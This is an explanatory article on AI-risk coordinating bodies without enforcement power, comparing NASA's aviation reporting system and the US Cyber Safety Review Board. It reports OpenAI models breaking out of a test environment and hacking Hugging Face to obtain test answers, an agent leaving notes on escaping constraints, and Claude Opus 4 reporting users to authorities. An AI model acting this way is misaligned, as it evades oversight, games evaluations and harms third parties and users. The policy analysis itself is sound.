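# Government bodies that coordinate on AI risk without enforcement powers

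## What these bodies are and how they differ from regulators

In AI policy, a coordinating body is a public body that gathers information about AI risks, advises the rest of government and brings agencies and companies together, but cannot issue binding orders or impose penalties. Britain, Japan and the United States have all set up such bodies since 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does similar work across borders. Much of this work concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

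A regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration licenses pilots and airlines, can ground an aircraft, and can fine an airline that flies it anyway. A coordinating body has no licences to withdraw and no power to ban, order or fine. If an AI company ignores its advice, the body can ask again, tell a minister or tell the public.

These bodies vary a lot. Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters was established by an act of parliament and is chaired by the prime minister, while Britain's Central AI Risk Function is a team inside a government department. Some bodies can only request documents, but others have an information-gathering power, meaning legal authority to demand documents, data or testimony. The right to publish findings also varies, and it matters a good deal to a body with few other ways to apply pressure.

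The US Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, is harder to classify. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The task force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of problems would "not be tolerated". Its first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so on paper it has no way to enforce that warning. But one of its leaders, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*, is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency that can take companies to court. Companies will presumably consider that when deciding how to respond to the task force.

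### What they do

Most coordinating bodies do some mix of seven jobs:

- Collecting incident information. A vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards), Stan reported.
- Keeping a risk register, which is a running list of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and who is responsible for dealing with it. In Britain the Central AI Risk Function does this for AI.
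- Testing models by agreement. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary memorandums that let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describe the arrangement.
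- Finding where guidance is missing. The Super Intelligence Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including what it calls "model control and accountability".
- Issuing guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that organisations may follow or ignore.
- Bringing agencies and companies together. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, ran a simulated AI incident with the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir around the table.
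- Organising a response. CISA writes the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber emergency, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to add AI to them.

Work on one of these jobs can help with another. Egan and colleagues write that CISA's June 2024 exercise and a second one that September shaped the guidance it issued in January 2025 on how companies can share information about AI security.

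A body that is good at one job is not necessarily good at another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, makes this point in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions that depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after a specific event. Incident response is containing the damage while the event is still going on, and an agency that receives many reports can still have no staff on call to do this.

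### From asking to penalising

The five main ways a public body can influence a company are, in rising order of force, asking, publishing, demanding information, giving orders and imposing penalties. A coordinating body can ask, can usually publish, and in a few cases can demand information. Enforcement powers begin with the legal authority to order a company to act or stop, and include the authority to penalise it if it refuses.

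A government request can carry a lot of political weight. In September 2026 leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By December the companies had agreed to hire those auditors before the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It can also be hard to tell a request from a requirement. Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*) described the government's August 2026 arrangement for reviewing frontier models as voluntary. A week or so earlier Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research centre, had written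 that the White House was "de facto requiring" safety tests before release (Toner, 2026, *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*).

An unfavorable published finding hurts a company's reputation somewhat and may lose it some customers. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use and easier to attack in certain ways. CAISI needed no one's permission to publish the comparison, which did not oblige DeepSeek to change anything.

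Companies cannot lawfully refuse when the government uses a legal power to demand information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the US president order a study of an industry and subpoena companies for the facts. The government carried out 17 such studies between 2018 and 2024, and in October 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report on their most capable models. Egan and colleagues note that the act's main authorities lapsed in September 2025 and that Congress had not renewed them by that November. The power is limited, since a company that answers fully can carry on as before, but lacking it can still hinder a body's work. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major hacks, could not compel testimony, and companies became reluctant to talk during its last inquiry.

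Whether a body acts as a regulator can depend on whom it is dealing with. CISA is something like a regulator towards the rest of government, but a coordinating body towards the companies that build AI. Its emergency directives bind civilian federal agencies. In 2024, for instance, it gave them two days to disconnect a piece of remote-access software that had a critical flaw. It can only encourage private companies to do the same.

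No US agency had clear power to order an AI model switched off when two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company in July 2026. A White House official said Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

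### Compulsory reports to a body that cannot punish

Whether a company must report is separate from how much power the body receiving the report has. Legislators can require a company to report to an office that has no power over the company's conduct.

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, separates incident reporting from enforcement. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, which does not regulate AI companies, and the state attorney general can go to court if a developer fails to comply. An older example is the National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard runs as a single point of contact for accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how the center passes reports of pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of train accidents to the railway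 regulator.

These arrangements are not the norm. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine. When the law requires companies to report to government, the reports usually go to a regulator, to hold the companies to account. If another body receives them, the aim is generally to learn from what went wrong. Few systems try to do both, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candour that learning depends on.

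### Incidents and near-misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits people have set for it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. These definitions vary across laws and databases. Wei and Heim, for example, treat near-misses as one type of incident and call the other type "harm events".

The OpenAI case of July 2026 was an incident under any of these definitions. OpenAI was giving two models a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment without internet access. The models found unknown software flaws, moved across the company's network to a machine with an internet connection, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that the answers to the test were there. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes the sequence.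 It would have been a near-miss if OpenAI's staff had caught the models looking for a way out before they found one.

Other events are harder to sort. Reuters reported, according to CNAS, that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's systems, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The notes may have harmed nobody, so one official might log them as an incident and another as a near-miss. A vague reporting rule would let a company decide they were neither.

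Near-misses matter because they are far more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another medical estimate puts near-misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Wei and Heim say only that AI might follow a similar pattern. If it does, a system that counts only harm will miss most of the evidence. In 2024, the best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harm from systems already in use, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024).

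### Why governments want the information

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan and colleagues, makes the fullest case that the US government lacks the information it needs about AI. It calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". Governments knew what the first nuclear weapons could do because they built them in their own laboratories, but private companies build frontier AI, and the people who train the models hold most of the knowledge of what they can do and how they fail. Four of these companies expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, while CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million that year.

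Those people lack some of what the government knows, particularly about weapons. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency since early 2024 because its staff could not judge on their own how dangerous a model's nuclear knowledge was. Egan and colleagues add that many of the useful responses to AI risk, such as stronger biodefence or better protection for power grids, take a long time to build. Officials therefore need to learn of a new capability well before it causes trouble.

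Companies share information voluntarily, but unevenly. Egan and colleagues found that the documents accompanying Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, recorded a promise from Anthropic to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections than a set level, but found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents.

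Ordinary users probably won't report many AI problems to these bodies, judging by consumer reports about other products. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

Even an honest company sees only its own models, so it can't easily tell whether a behavior is peculiar to them or common across the industry. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, when testers encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or to journalists. Critics treated this as a problem with Claude. Researchers then tried similar scenarios on other companies' models, and several of them sometimes did the same. Anthropic was criticized for a tendency that much of the industry shared, which gives companies a reason not to disclose.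 The case also shows why pooling reports is useful, since nobody could have seen the pattern from one company's tests.

Egan and colleagues' argument rests mostly on incentives and a handful of cases. In November 2025, they could not point to a serious AI incident that the government had missed. The Hugging Face hack, eight months later, gave them a much better example. Toner wrote that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the government about it. The government learned of the hack because the two companies chose to disclose it. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. CNAS quotes an outside researcher as saying that the public had not heard of them because companies feel more pressure to disclose when somebody else gets hurt.

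The hack also complicates the argument, because the available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not learn of it until about a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly. A government that relied only on OpenAI's reports would have learned of it just as late. This is a reason to collect reports from victims, customers and outside researchers as well as from developers.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad definitions will produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and argues that near-misses should be reported through voluntary channels. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the duty narrow. Still, the worry is reasonable for an office of CAISI's size.

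Whether one of these bodies is worth having depends on what it learned that officials would not have found out anyway, what changed because of it, and how long it lasted.

The second question is usually the hardest to answer, because companies often change their products and rarely say why. CAISI has one fairly clear example, from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart had exposed weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. On the third question, even legal force doesn't guarantee that a measure will last. Biden's October 2023 order imposed a legally binding reporting requirement, which lasted fifteen months, until Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

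## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976 without any power to give orders or punish anyone. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and sends warnings to whoever can act on them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system. People who write about AI incidents often cite it as a model.

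### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach 44 miles out without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although their chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

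Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in October, descending to 1,800 feet too early. They landed safely and noticed the error only when they reviewed the chart. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United, which had recently set up an internal scheme that let pilots report problems anonymously. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) says the airline sent its own pilots a reminder about approach clearances but saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It did contact the FAA's tower at Dulles, and its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles and watch the flights on radar when they had time.

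Accounts differ on whether the FAA was notified. NASA's 1996 history says it was, while the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* says the airline kept the event within its own system. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report this sort of hazard, so there was no formal way to pass on what was discussed with one tower.

Better reporting might not have been enough, though. The NTSB found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terminology, and had not resolved the problem. Witnesses also told the investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions for fear of punishment, and they asked for a reporting system with immunity.

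The FAA started a program for reporting aviation incidents in May 1975. The agency promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident if somebody reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which would protect names only on written request and as far as the law allowed. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular that launched the program, conceded that many incidents might go unreported because people feared FAA enforcement.

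That fear persisted. William Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that "misgivings" about the regulator's role soon became obvious. In August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement for NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots, to take over the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) explained that a third party would better protect people's anonymity, so more of them would come forward. NASA began receiving reports on 15 April 1976.

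### What happens to a report

A pilot who misreads a clearance and drops below the assigned altitude without a collision can report the error on a form, online or on paper. The form has a section called the identification strip for the pilot's name and telephone number. To qualify for protection from penalties, the pilot must send the form within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

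Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the submitter's name still on them.

For everything else, the analysts combine reports about the same event and pick out those that deserve closer study. They can call the pilot to clear up anything vague in the report. This is a good reason to ask for names instead of taking anonymous tips. In the first three months, about 99% of reporters gave enough detail to be called back. But the analysts cannot call the controller or the airline to check the story. Reynard wrote that the system's mandate prohibited this and that it had no resources for investigations anyway.

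Analysts then de-identify the report by removing details that would reveal who made it, including the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers. NASA date-stamps the identification strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

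Fewer than 20% of reports end up in the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Anyone can search these de-identified records online. If a report describes a hazard that still exists, such as a misleading chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA also sends a de-identified alert to the airport, the FAA office or whoever else could fix it. NASA raises some of these alerts again in a monthly call with the FAA.

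### What the protection covers

Reporting protection limits how a report can be used against the person or company that made it. For ASRS, a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prohibits the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes.

The FAA can still hear about the same violation from somebody else, for instance a controller, and open a case. This is where the stamped strip becomes useful. Under the FAA's current circular, the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

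- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no evidence that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within the ten days.

This waiver is FAA policy, set out in a circular that does not have the force of law, so it is less secure than the regulation. In 1976 it covered everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not reported it, and did not require a clean record. The FAA narrowed it in July 1979 after a dispute over whether people who filed reports needed a waiver at all. Reynard thought the change probably saved the programme, because the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He could imagine a successful system without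 any waiver, but considered the ban on using reports essential.

Pilots often file reports to get the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide for members from the legal service of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

### What the reports have changed

By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received fewer, 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. The NASA briefing gives a total of 106,087 reports for 2023. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) noted that officials expected about 243 alerts that year.

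In February 2026, about one report in 250 led to an alert, compared with one in eleven during the system's first three months. The other reports may still be useful, since several that look trivial separately can together reveal a common cause.

The oldest and best evidence on what recipients do with alerts comes from *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). It counted 130 alerts in the system's first three months and 108 replies, mostly about hazards within the FAA's control. In 70 cases the recipient had fixed the problem, was fixing it or planned to. Work had begun before the alert arrived in 19 of these cases, so the alert may have prompted the fix or plan in the other 51. Another 27 replies said that there was no problem, or that the alert was wrong or too vague to investigate.

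One fix concerned an artillery range in Kansas. Someone reported to the system that pilots could not reliably find out whether the range was in use, and described seven recent occurrences. The FAA found that its local flight service station had no standard way to check. From then on, the station was to ask the regional control centre at the start of each day.

Recent examples are similar in scale. In 2023, the Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing taxiway markings by promising to repaint, enlarge and move a painted X. After another alert that year, an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts had conflicting information about a holding pattern and set a date to correct them.

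NASA also credits ASRS with "considerable" input to a much bigger change, the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. That is NASA's assessment of its own programme, and it is hard to say whether the rule would have been adopted without ASRS. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The most important safety measure to follow TWA 514 was an FAA order requiring airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. The FAA credits this equipment and its successors with helping to cut such crashes from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million, but there is no comparable figure for ASRS.

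### What the system cannot do

People choose whether to report to ASRS, so its totals cannot show how often anything happens. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that argues for confidential reporting, warns that readers sometimes mistake the reports for a representative sample. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but far fewer people were flying in the first year of the pandemic, so the drop is little evidence of whether flying had become safer. The waiver also distorts the numbers, because it gives pilots an extra reason to report mistakes they suspect a controller noticed.

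A NASA briefing states that ASRS has "no direct authority" to correct safety problems and works through the cooperation of others. It often needs to persuade the FAA, which does have that authority.

ASRS is a poor example of a body succeeding on its own without enforcement powers, because the FAA supplies the money, the immunity and many of the fixes. The FAA also gives people much of their reason to report, since a promise not to suspend a licence matters only if the agency does suspend licences.

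### How well the comparison with AI holds up

AI researchers have borrowed from aviation since at least 2020, when *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* introduced the AI Incident Database, modeled partly on aviation's accident records. But the paper noted that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas AI can fail almost anywhere people use it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI databases lack the specialist investigators behind aviation's public records.

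The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, also have nothing like the waiver. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that neither offers people any incentive to report. By May 2024 they had recorded 657 and 905 separate incidents, respectively, while NASA receives about 400 reports every working day.

Other authors focus more on confidentiality and immunity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of how confidential channels can encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union should separate AI incident reporting from liability, as aviation does, and set up independent investigators. But it also cites a broader study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that each offers partial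 lessons for AI but not a complete template.

The biggest difference is in who reports. ASRS receives reports from many thousands of individuals, most of them describing their own mistakes, and many hold a licence that the FAA could suspend. The handful of companies that build frontier AI have no equivalent licence to lose, so the government has much less to offer them in return for a report. Their reasons to fear reporting are lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals learning how their systems work. A waiver like the FAA's would not protect them from any of these, because it covers only the regulator's own penalties.

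*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes incident disclosure as a collective action problem, since a developer that discloses an incident cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs. It suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party, which is roughly NASA's role in aviation. AI reports would be much harder to de-identify, however. Removing a pilot's name hides the pilot among thousands of others, but an account of the Hugging Face hack would point to very few developers even with every name removed.

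The reporting schemes that airlines run for their own staff are probably a closer match. The NASA paper is less favorable to these schemes. It warns that legal and financial liability can distort what a company finds out about itself, even with limited immunity, and that companies may suppress information that would embarrass them or help a competitor. Airlines can disclose their own violations directly to the regulator through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is separate from ASRS and is listed in an FAA enforcement order (2007).

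An engineer at an AI company looks more like the pilot in this comparison. The OpenAI employee who told *TIME* about earlier incidents had the kind of first-hand knowledge that ASRS is good at collecting. But engineers have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, and the FAA's waiver was not designed to stop airlines from firing employees.

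## The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a coordinating body within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), investigated major cybersecurity incidents from 2022 to 2025. It completed three reviews, each a long public report on one software flaw, hacking group or intrusion, whereas NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System handles thousands of small reports a month. The board's third report, published in April 2024, strongly criticised Microsoft. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were working on a fourth review.

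### Members and powers

President Biden called for the board in a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, and its first members joined in February 2022. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), it served in an "advisory capacity only".

The board began with 15 members from the federal government and the private sector, according to ITPro's *DHS establishes the nation’s first Cyber Safety Review Board*. The director of CISA, which is part of DHS, appointed them. CISA also managed and funded the board, MeriTalk reported.

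According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign the board a case. The secretary also had to convene the board after any incident serious enough for the government to set up a special coordination group. After each review, the board sent its recommendations to the secretary. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies and agencies agreeing to talk.

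### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first review concerned Log4j, a free software component that many companies had built into their products. Researchers had found serious flaws in it in late 2021. The board predicted that the problem would be "endemic", with vulnerable copies staying in use for a long time. In December 2023 the internet company Cloudflare reported that Log4j was still a top target for attackers, and CISA pointed out that this confirmed the board's prediction.

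The second review covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorted companies and public bodies. The board asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to act against SIM swapping. In this fraud, a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone and then receives the victim's login codes. The FCC adopted rules against it in November 2023, and its chairwoman said the agency was following the board's recommendation. This is the clearest case of the board's advice leading to change, and it required a regulator that could write binding rules. Advice alone worked more slowly, and in September 2023 hackers used techniques similar to those of Lapsus$ against the casino companies Caesars and MGM.

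About 100 companies and other organisations took part in these two reviews. Neither review centred on the failings of a single company, which probably made it easier to cooperate.

### How hackers got into Microsoft's email service

In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government got into Microsoft-hosted mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

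When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's system issues a token, or digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained one of these keys, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but never did. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

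Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which had discovered it. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written an alert that searched the log for odd behaviour. Customers on cheaper licences, including British victims, did not have this log, which made it harder for Britain's cybersecurity agency to check what Microsoft said.

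### How the board got its evidence

DHS announced the review in August 2023. The board gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, several of its competitors, government agencies that had responded to the hack, and the office of a congressman whose email the hackers had read. All took part voluntarily. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers, and the board thanked it for its "full cooperation".

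Google, Amazon and Oracle told the board how they protected their own login systems. Google, for instance, had redesigned its system to keep a record of the passes it issued, so that it could recognise a forgery. The three companies had an obvious commercial interest in helping with an inquiry into Microsoft, but their evidence allowed the board to show that Microsoft lacked protections its competitors already used. Microsoft was unlikely to make that comparison in its own account of the hack.

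The board also got Microsoft to correct a public error. In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post suggesting that the hackers had found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon determined that it had no evidence that any crash dump had contained the key. Early in the review, it told the board that the errors were "not material". In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but left it up.

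The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would underestimate their own risk. The board kept asking when a correction would appear. In one written reply, Microsoft said describing how it was considering an update would reveal privileged legal advice. Microsoft added a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

### What the board found and recommended

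The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It pointed to decisions Microsoft had made over several years. After a large cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys by hand, without an automatic system to take over. It also failed to notice that hackers had compromised the laptop of an employee at a company it had acquired, and let the laptop connect to its network.

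Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses without establishing how the hackers had stolen the key. That gap does not undermine the board's main conclusion, because if Microsoft had replaced its keys regularly, a key from 2016 would have been useless in 2023, however the hackers got it. The finding about Microsoft's culture is more of a judgement, since the board inferred the company's priorities from a series of mistakes. In *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security expert Adam Shostack called the report a "well-earned rebuke" that gave Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

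The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and to consider putting new features on hold until security had improved. It asked all cloud companies to:

- give customers security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months;
- report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government, even when no law requires it; and
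- promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.

The board tried to make up for its lack of power in some of its recommendations. It wanted CISA to check every year which security practices the big cloud companies followed, and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It also proposed changes to FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for use by federal agencies. These included special reviews after serious incidents, which could affect whether a service kept its authorisation. Companies would find this harder to ignore than the board's advice because the federal government is a large customer.

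### What happened afterwards

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the review began but before the board published its report. Days after the report came out, Joyce (2024), who had represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its security. In May 2024 the company said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. The following month its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

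It is hard to say how much of this the board caused, because Microsoft had just suffered a very public hack and in January 2024 disclosed another, by Russian hackers. The corrected blog post is much easier to credit to the board, because Microsoft had known about the error for months and fixed it only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

The effect on federal agencies is even harder to trace. The board had no role in carrying out its recommendations, and by early 2025 it had no members left to publish a follow-up.

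### Conflicts of interest and the choice of cases

Private-sector members kept their jobs while they served, so they might have gone easy on their employers or hard on competitors. The founding members included a lawyer at Microsoft and an executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Safety Review Board*.

CISA responded that members served in a personal capacity, disclosed their finances and stayed out of any review that involved their employer or its competitors. Career ethics lawyers at DHS decided who had to withdraw. Twelve members took part in the Microsoft review, eight of them federal officials. The other four came from a think tank, a bank, a non-profit and Verizon, and none worked for Microsoft or for the cloud companies that gave evidence for comparison with Microsoft's. But the recusal rule excludes some of the people who know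 most about the technology.

These rules did not satisfy Representative Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. In 2025 he wrote that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest" and asked DHS to review the board's structure before reviving it. His claim was too strong, given the rules on withdrawal, but those rules dealt with private interests and not with the government's own. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all gave evidence to the Microsoft review, and each also had an official on the board that assessed that evidence.

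The government's control over which cases the board reviewed caused a related problem. Biden's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies in 2020. The White House and DHS gave it Log4j instead, saying this was the most important first use of its expertise. The choice may have been sensible, but it also spared the government an inquiry into its own defences. Herr (2024), a cybersecurity researcher, told a Senate hearing that the United States had had similar disputes over the membership, size and independence of its air crash investigators. A civil aviation body first appeared in the 1920s, and the NTSB did not take its present form until the 1970s.

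### Would subpoenas have helped?

The Biden administration supported a bill that would have let the board subpoena information it could not get voluntarily. Only federal members would have voted on subpoenas, presumably so that members from private companies could not force competitors to hand over documents.

The Microsoft review is weak evidence for the change. The company cooperated, and when it withheld information it cited legal privilege, which can also defeat a subpoena. But Microsoft had reasons to cooperate that other companies may not share, since the government was a major customer and one of the victims. The last review, of the Chinese-linked Salt Typhoon hacking of American telephone networks, is better evidence. Egan and colleagues describe companies becoming reluctant to talk.

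### The dismissals

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* and SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* both quote his memo, which gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board's Salt Typhoon review stopped, and its findings were never published in a report.

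The administration did not need Congress's permission, because an executive order and a departmental charter had created the board. In Federal News Network's *Establishing a cyber safety review board*, when the board was new, Karen Evans, who had overseen federal information technology under George W. Bush, had anticipated the need for a law.

In a letter announced in May 2025, four Democratic senators asked DHS to bring the board back (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By late November 2026, DHS had still not named any new members, and no other federal body had taken over the board's work (Hanson, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, 2026).

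That month Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the FAA stopped departures at every US airport, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and a classified National Security Agency network went down. Officials did not blame hackers for any of these failures. Each organisation explained its own failure, and no federal agency published an account covering all of them. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) called the old board "imperfect" but wanted something like it to test the companies' explanations and find out whether a rush to patch flaws discovered by AI was to blame. The old board might not have taken the case, since it never reviewed an accidental outage.

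### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The bill followed hacks by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which the companies had largely investigated themselves. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board with subpoena power and its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The board would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near-misses and gaps in regulation. It would not assign legal fault or liability.

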